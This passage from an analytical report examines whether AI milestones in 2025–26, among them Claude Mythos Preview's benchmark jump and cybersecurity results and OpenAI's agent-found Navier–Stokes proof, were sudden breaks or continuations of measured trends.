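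Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Nvidia's hardware and promised 400,000 more of its processors. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was his second such declaration that year and said he sounded like he was selling chips. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised GPT-5, replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions".

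Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that the post sounded like marketing, but accused critics such as Marcus of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Without an agreed definition, no test score could show that Astra had reached AGI. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors were unimpressed.

Some developers reacted more to the pace of releases than to the label. One programmer in a Taiwanese news report on that week (葉, 2026, *AI發展是否走到轉捩點？*, "Has AI development reached a turning point?") feared that new models could quickly make months or years of work obsolete, and was switching to shorter projects and more experiments. Willison's November essay lists Astra among the Fable-class models, at a level he thinks Fable 5 had reached in June, and doesn't name it as a separate inflection point.

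## Claude Mythos Preview and the measurement of a step change, 2026

Claude Fable 5, the model behind Willison's second inflection point, belongs to a family that Anthropic revealed by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. In one, a draft blog post about a finished model called Claude Mythos, Anthropic described a new tier of model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, its largest until then. When Fortune asked about the draft, a spokesperson said Anthropic considered the model "a step change and the most capable we've built to date".

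Reporters had not yet seen any test results, so the language of a sudden break came from the developer.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations that maintain important software, which could use it only for security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Anthropic restricted access mainly because Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them with little human help. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over possible misuse, but Anthropic could point to flaws its model had already found.

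Some coverage expressed alarm. *How scary is Claude Mythos* stressed that Mythos could turn a known flaw in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.6. On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which beat the latest models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks, but Axios covered the release under the headline *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

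### Amodei's smooth exponential

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally describes progress in smoother terms. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's V3 an expected point on a curve of falling costs, and in 2026 he titled an essay "Policy on the AI exponential". In a Bloomberg interview that June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he had seen "this kind of smooth exponential" throughout his career. He said that nothing seems to happen for a long time, then a little does, "and then zoom, it goes crazy".

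Amodei was talking mainly about the size of his company. He had watched its growth on a graph for years and expected it to overtake its rivals in revenue at about the time it did. But that growth was less smooth than he made it sound. He said in the same interview that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, and that its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace he did not expect to last. At tenfold a year, tripling takes 5.7 months, so revenue got almost three months ahead of the plan in one quarter.

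He also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. But the company's refusal to sell the model made news, so its interests were mixed.

Comparing Anthropic's two descriptions of progress requires a measure of capability. Anthropic introduced one in section 2.3.6 of the system card.

### How test scores become one index

The measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Anthropic calls the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

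Few models have taken every test, so a simple average would reward those that had taken only easy ones. The index avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the model and the difficulty of the test together. In its usual form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The formula closely resembles the Elo formula for chess, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

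Each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A straight line on this index therefore means the odds grow exponentially, which is compatible with Amodei's choice of word.

The formula also shows why Anthropic could not measure Mythos Preview precisely. Suppose that two models have capabilities of 155 and 160, and that a is 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, they should score 50 and 73 per cent, a difference that is easy to detect. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the scores should be 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks had difficulties below Mythos Preview's capability, so they showed that the model was strong but gave little information about how strong.

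To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. In June it put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The interval accounts for chance in which benchmarks Anthropic included, but not for the possibility that the whole collection favours skills the company was working on. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

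Scores on Epoch AI's public index are not comparable with those on Anthropic's version, because few models and tests link Anthropic's private data to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists public scores of 157 for Opus 4.7 and 156 for Anthropic's February model. Anthropic's version put Opus 4.7 at about 154.

### One jump, three slope ratios

Anthropic then asked whether its models were improving faster than before. It plotted only the models that had set a new high score, each at its best settings. It fitted one straight line to the period before a chosen breakpoint and another to the period after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

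Anthropic did this three times, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis in a forecasting newsletter, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released in February.

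The ratio varies so much because the later line has very few points and covers very little time. If one model stands above an otherwise steady trend, and the later line runs from the old trend to that model, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the trend / months since the breakpoint)

For a model five months ahead of the trend, the ratio is 3.5 if the breakpoint is two months before its release and about 1.4 if the breakpoint is a year before. Anthropic's fits are slightly more complicated because the later line may include other models, but the effect is the same. A ratio of 4.3 is therefore not a forecast that progress will continue at 4.3 times the old rate.

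Any new model might look like a break from the trend when it first appears. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the calculation for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend depended heavily on the data and method, and that it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

### Five months ahead, or eight months of progress?

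Opus 4.7 allowed a simpler estimate. In the system card for that model, Anthropic drew a straight line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the trend line, or less than one month ahead of it, so Anthropic's ordinary products were still on their old trend.

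The newsletter's title gives a larger figure, more than eight months of progress in two. The two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, multiplied by the highest slope ratio, 4.28, give 8.6. Most of the difference arises because the eight months include the two months of progress that the trend already predicted, while the five months count only the excess over the trend.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress made in two months | Months ahead of the old trend |
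|---|---|---|
| Highest slope ratio | 8.6 months | 6.6 |
| Line in the Opus 4.7 system card | 7.1 months | 5.1 |
| Scores read off Anthropic's April chart | 6.1 months | 4.1 |

The last row comes from the same newsletter, whose writer read the chart by eye and found a gap of about eight points between the two models, while the highest slope ratio implies a gap of about 11. The writer noticed the mismatch and suspected an error in reading the chart, but it could also arise because a fitted line doesn't have to pass exactly through each model's score.

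The uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own score matters more than any of these choices. Applying the score's 95 per cent interval to the 5.8-point gap puts the model between three and nine months ahead, even if the old line was exactly right. The score is therefore good evidence of a jump, though it gives only a rough estimate of the size.

Five months is tiny by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. But that standard, designed for technologies like ships and cotton gins, is not much help with a measure as new as the AECI. The AECI line begins only in 2024, and ten years of progress along it would be 136 points, nearly five times the whole rise between June 2024 and Mythos Preview. Five months is large compared with the two months that separated Mythos Preview from its predecessor.

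### What caused the bend

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses an important threshold if AI speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. A sudden bend in the trend could be the first sign of such a speedup, so Anthropic looked for the cause and gave four reasons for thinking it was something else.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains it could identify. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it can support least in public, because the details would reveal its research, but it told outside reviewers more.

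Anthropic also pointed out that the trend up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI speedup of that work would have come from earlier models. This is a reason not to attribute the bend in the trend to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that people rather than earlier models caused the bend.

The third reason was that research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. To double the pace of progress, the gain in productivity would have to be roughly ten times larger.

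This argument depends on an uncertain conversion rate. Suppose that

speed-up of progress = (gain in productivity)^k

If doubling progress takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a fourfold gain would make it about 1.75 times as fast. His estimate implies a k of about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would double progress. Anthropic was below its threshold on both estimates, but much closer to it on Greenblatt's.

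The fourfold figure is weak because it came from an informal poll of 130 employees who chose to answer. METR later told Anthropic that it suspected the answers were too high. Measures of output can mislead too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two "inflection points" in the amount of code its engineers produce, and says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

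Anthropic's last reason was that when it followed up on early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contribution turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on claims of success, so it could catch exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

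These reasons make AI-driven acceleration an unlikely explanation for the bend, though outsiders have to take the strongest one largely on trust. A simpler possible explanation is the model's size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributed the jump to Mythos's extra size, and perhaps to a longer delay before Anthropic evaluated it. AlphaGo's rise in 2015 also owed much to a sudden increase in computing power. Moving to a larger class of model gives a company a gain that it can't repeat every two months. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line fits this explanation, but Anthropic has not published enough about either model's training to settle the question.

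### What later models did to the trend

Only later models could show whether this was a one-off gain or a lasting acceleration.

| Model | Date of announcement or system card, 2026 | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
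| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 places the model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, based on a reduced set of 11 benchmarks. Because Opus 4.8 set no record, the slope ratios did not change.

Mythos 5 was a better test because it did set a record. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview had nine weeks earlier. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the gain would have been 2.3 points. At 4.3 times that rate it would have been about ten points, and even at 1.86 times, more than four. Anthropic concluded that its models were improving at the same rate as before, along a line "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump.

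Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, but it was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further acceleration but called the picture "not conclusive". In September, after Mythos 5.1 scored a similar distance above the old trend, Anthropic was more definite, saying the evidence suggested that the jump was "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up progress.

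Small differences in the table mean little, because Anthropic recalculates every model's score when it adds new data. Between July and September, Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 to 159.5 without any change to the model. That drop equals about a month and a half of progress.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 seems to conflict with the company's conclusion. The dates explain part of the conflict. A single five-month jump within 12 months means 17 months of progress in 12, or about 1.4 times the old rate. This is within the range METR considers plausible but well below its central estimate. If the central estimate is right, something besides the Mythos Preview jump sped up progress, and its effect does not show up in the AECI.

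On the AECI alone, "step change" and "smooth exponential" can both be accurate, because they describe different lengths of time. Anthropic's best score rose by about 29 points between June 2024 and April 2026, and the Mythos Preview jump accounts for 5.8 of those points, or about a fifth. The jump looks like a break when Mythos Preview is compared only with the model before it, but the scores over the whole period form a fairly straight line with a bump near the end.

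But progress that is "smooth" in this sense is less predictable than it sounds. Someone who trusted the line in March 2026 would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in September. Five months' less warning is serious for someone responsible for a hospital's computer security, even if the line looks smooth again a year later.

### Cybersecurity skills

Anthropic's strongest claims were about cybersecurity. Sceptics soon pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

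Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Even the low end for Mythos Preview departs from the trend, although the two models' intervals overlap.

Some of the disagreement came from people testing different models under the same name. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one that it gave to its partners in April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only when researchers published harder benchmarks.

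Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found a clear jump in this skill. Anthropic's Firefox results also show one, but they depend heavily on the scoring rule. Anthropic's figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' safeguards switched off.

| Model | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
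| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Mythos Preview was eight times as successful as Opus 4.8 if only full successes count, but about a quarter more successful if partial successes count too. An alarming comparison such as 72 per cent with 1 per cent therefore reflects both a real advance and a scoring rule that excludes earlier models' partial successes. The rule is still reasonable, because an attack that only partly works may do no harm.

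It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a jump in finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the total was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May, a spike that coincides with the model's release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

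Project Glasswing, however, came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI ran a programme of its own. When organisations suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws, they will find more even if their tools are no better. The security startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models could have found those flaws themselves. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough to compare models at finding flaws, so it could not say how much better Mythos Preview was for the same money.

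The best-known counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and even a better tool would find few flaws if few remained.

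Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this work probably lies in checking suspected flaws after it finds them. Because the model is good at building exploits, it can test whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that it raised few false alarms, which saves time for the people who read the reports.

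## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line.

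### What the agents proved

The equations apply Newton's second law of motion to every point in a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. Friction tends to smooth the motion. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity.

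OpenAI's agents constructed a flow that blows up. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. The centre of the vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even as the speed grows without bound.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever is left over. But that force will usually blow up too, and it is no surprise that an infinite force can cause infinite speed. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

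The official problem can be solved either by proving that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, or by giving an example of a flow that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force. OpenAI's example uses such a force, so it counts as a solution, but it left open whether a fluid could break down without one. The proof has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

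### Step change and snapshot

OpenAI described its result in terms of both sudden and gradual progress. It said that "the step change in performance" of an internal model, in training since 28 August, had helped inspire the attempt, and that AI had entered its next period of progress. It also called the result "a snapshot in time" and credited substantial earlier work by mathematicians and AI researchers. It did not intend to claim the prize.

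The headlines differed mainly in how certain they were and whom they credited. A *New York Times* report, reprinted by The Straits Times under the headline *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), attributed the claim to the company. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, was more cautious. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, credited the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" just below it. The article said the proof might mark a "fundamental turning point" in how mathematicians tackle difficult problems.

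Smithsonian Magazine described the problem as, in its simplest terms, a yes-or-no question. Mathematicians can make progress on such a question for decades before one proof settles it. A famous problem is like a match against a world champion in this respect, except that nobody can schedule the solution.

Three months earlier, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had said in its summary that new results challenged AI's promise in this field and suggested "a more human path forward". AI solved the problem that summer, but it used ideas that two people had developed without AI.

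### The layers beneath the proof

Those two people were Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who both work in Madrid. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion had begun to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Their fluid was inside a cylinder, whose walls might have caused the blowup. Most researchers then used computers to search for blowups, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method in his 2021 dissertation that did not need a computer. By 2023, he and Córdoba had used it to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough outside force.

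The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the general strategy. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple on a much finer scale. The larger flow amplifies the ripple until it dominates, shortly before the blowup, and can amplify a still finer one. After infinitely many layers, the flow is no longer smooth. Each layer also requires a small correction to the outside force. If a correction has amplitude a and its ripples have frequency k, then roughly

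size of its nth derivative = a × kⁿ

A smooth force has finite derivatives of every order, so the corrections must shrink faster than any power of k grows. The corrections in the 2023 construction did not shrink that fast.

In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, took the next step by making the force smooth for the Euler equations and two simpler systems, with a great deal of help from AI models. On the evening of 7 September, Tao described this as enough of a breakthrough that Navier–Stokes looked "very feasible" in the near future. OpenAI announced its solution the next morning.

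Meanwhile, Tao (2026) had drawn attention to another independent result, a promising candidate for an Euler blowup without any force. The group behind it had used AI relatively little and still had to prove that the candidate worked.

"10,000 agents in 88 hours" therefore describes only the last stage, and it leaves out the human direction that stage involved. OpenAI's staff gave the agents several problems, and about 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, switched to a further-trained model when one became available, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, which is about a century for a single agent.

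The last stage was still difficult because even slight friction changes how a fluid behaves. Neither Buckmaster and Alpöge nor the method's inventors had solved Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### The credit dispute

Buckmaster announced his joint results with Alpöge just before midnight on 7 September. They had planned to make the proofs more readable first, but hurried after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster said one of the papers could only be called "AI slop" and apologised for it.

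The two had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster appeared to suggest OpenAI might have gained access to their work. He did not accuse the company outright, and said he didn't know whether it had used their data. The choice of method made him suspicious, because hardly anyone else was trying to reach a blowup through a smooth force, and he thought a model given only the problem was unlikely to settle on that approach within days.

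OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its attempt. It says it heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on them. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations.

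The choice of method is weak evidence of a leak. Breakdown under a smooth force is one of the official problem's four versions, and OpenAI assigned all four to its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their ideas. But outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they have to rely on the company's word. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

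*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a check in Lean. They first calculated an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations, in a more readable paper.

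The November proof for Navier–Stokes would also have answered the prize question, because zero is a smooth force. It can't settle the dispute about September, but it suggests that somebody would have solved the problem by the end of 2026 without OpenAI's agents, especially since Tao calls the approach one of the expected ones.

### A steep climb

AI's record in mathematics before September looks more like rapid, continuous progress than a single jump. The results below differ too much to measure on one scale.

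| Date | Result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves the best known answers to 23 of 67 problems | The improvements were small |
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The problems had known answers |
| October 2025 | Ernest Ryu uses ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method | Ryu had to find and discard its errors |
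| February 2026 | An OpenAI model probably solves at least five of the ten research questions in the First Proof challenge | OpenAI had wrongly thought a sixth was correct |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old | It was a counterexample, not a new theory |
| August 2026 | An early version of Astra solves or advances ten long-standing problems | OpenAI did not say how many others it had tried |
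| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | They relied on an existing human strategy |

Quanta Magazine's article on the 2025 results, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), was published five months before the Navier–Stokes solution. It placed a "tipping point" in the summer of 2025 but added that the change did not come out of nowhere. OpenAI's own Olympiad team thought at the time that a large gap remained between competitions and research breakthroughs, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that several of Paul Erdős's open problems had been marked as solved with AI's help, but some solutions partly repeated existing work.

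Reactions to First Proof in February were restrained. OpenAI (2026) withdrew its claim to one solution after experts examined it, and *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In May, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reported the unit-distance result, which led to further discoveries by mathematicians. By 11 August, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) described the start of a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs". A specialist quoted in *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* (Science Media Centre Spain) thought Astra's results were not yet revolutionary, but that revolutionary ones might come soon.

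FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, gives a rough numerical trend. On its hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts Fable 5 at 88 per cent in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model at 98 per cent in September. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose about 50-fold in the first eight months, or by a factor of about 1.6 a month, and nearly sevenfold in the next three, or about 1.9 a month. The pace may not have changed, because Epoch AI revised the problems during this period and a single extra error would greatly alter the last ratio.

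The data for this trend end just before the Navier–Stokes proof. Astra already scored close to the test's maximum, and OpenAI published no scores for the stronger internal model, so outsiders can't check whether that model was a step change.

OpenAI also spent far more on Navier–Stokes than on the ten August problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding those solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently in total, though Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each. Navier–Stokes cost millions, at least a hundred times the total for the August solutions even if Willison is right.

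In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained the result as gradual progress. He said that reasoning models do better the longer they think, and that running many agents at once allows more thinking without waiting years. This is less efficient than having one agent think for longer, but much faster. Some of the apparent leap from August to September may therefore reflect how far OpenAI was willing to push an existing trend.

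In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compared the decade since AlphaGo to rumblings that had built into a "crescendo". This gradual build-up fits the record better than a single break in September. Buckmaster, however, described a turning point in how mathematicians work. He compared the moment to Deep Blue's match with Kasparov because a mathematician and a language model could now do work like his in a month.

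### Patel and Erdil

The year's mathematics led Patel (2026) to change his forecast for superintelligence. Early in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. An AI with persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas could therefore make a lot of progress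 there.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel does not think current models can do every office job, and says he has argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn holds them back. He expects automated AI research to remove such limits.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced by that last step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gave the same outcome a chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

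Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Lean could check the finished proof in hours, while a new training method may need a large experiment. Even 10,000 agents with good ideas would have to share the same chips. Erdil still expects rapid progress. He thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

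## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For most of the nine cases, the public account, the builders' account and the measurements disagree.

| Case | Public account | Builders' account | Measured trend | What changed outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A machine "unseated humanity", though many columnists shrugged | Years of better chips, search and chess knowledge | No ten-year jump in commercial programs; Deep Blue itself played too few games to place | Publicity for IBM |
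| Watson, 2011 | Machines overtake people again, and jobs may be next | "Incremental progress" towards a very ambitious goal | Fastest known gains in 2007–08; no earlier trend for comparison | IBM's decade in medicine, with poor results |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | A victory ten years early | Gradual improvement (2017); the start of an era (2026) | Roughly two to five years ahead of earlier programs | Interest in China, South Korean funding, later a change in how people play |
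| GPT-2 and ChatGPT, 2019–22 | A program "too dangerous to release", then a product like the iPhone | A larger GPT, then a familiar model that was easier to use | No dated trend for GPT-2; little gain on standard tests for ChatGPT | Hundreds of millions of users and a race between companies |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | A "Sputnik moment" | Efficient training; a rival called the cost normal | Cost roughly on trend | A record one-day loss for Nvidia, which recovered within a year |
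| GPT-5, 2025 | Progress hits a "wall" | "A significant leap" | Time horizon still doubling at about the old pace | Protests over the loss of GPT-4o |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | A change that users dated afterwards | "Inflection points" in the output of Anthropic's engineers | November models on trend; progress probably faster since | Some experienced programmers stopped writing code by hand |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | An alarming tool for hackers | "A step change" | About five months ahead, then the old pace | Restricted access and a surge in reported software flaws |
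| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | AI solves a million-dollar problem, amid a dispute over credit | A "step change", but also "a snapshot in time" | A steep climb in mathematics; no scores for the model itself | New forecasts, and new doubts about sharing unpublished work with AI tools |

Eight of the public accounts describe a leap forward, and the one for GPT-5 describes a sudden stop. The measurements support a jump above the trend for AlphaGo and Claude Mythos Preview. They can't rule one out for Deep Blue or for the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. In the other cases, something other than a jump probably made the event look sudden.

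### Why each case looked sudden

Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo each beat human champions in a public contest. They had approached the champions' level over months or years, but each contest had a date, a winner and an audience. Watson was already beating former champions in practice games the autumn before its broadcast.

Wider access explains most of ChatGPT's effect. Programmers could already build similar models into their own software, and ChatGPT made one available to the general public in November 2022. Access also helps to explain the panic over DeepSeek-R1, which began a week after the model's release, when the company's app had reached the top of Apple's American app store. Coding agents were on sale for months before many experienced programmers trusted them. Each programmer needed a different success rate before handing over a job saved time, so the press had no single date to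 report.

GPT-5 seemed less impressive because people who had used GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had already seen much of the improvement since GPT-4 arrive gradually. With Navier–Stokes, earlier progress went almost unnoticed because a problem counts as unsolved until somebody completes the solution.

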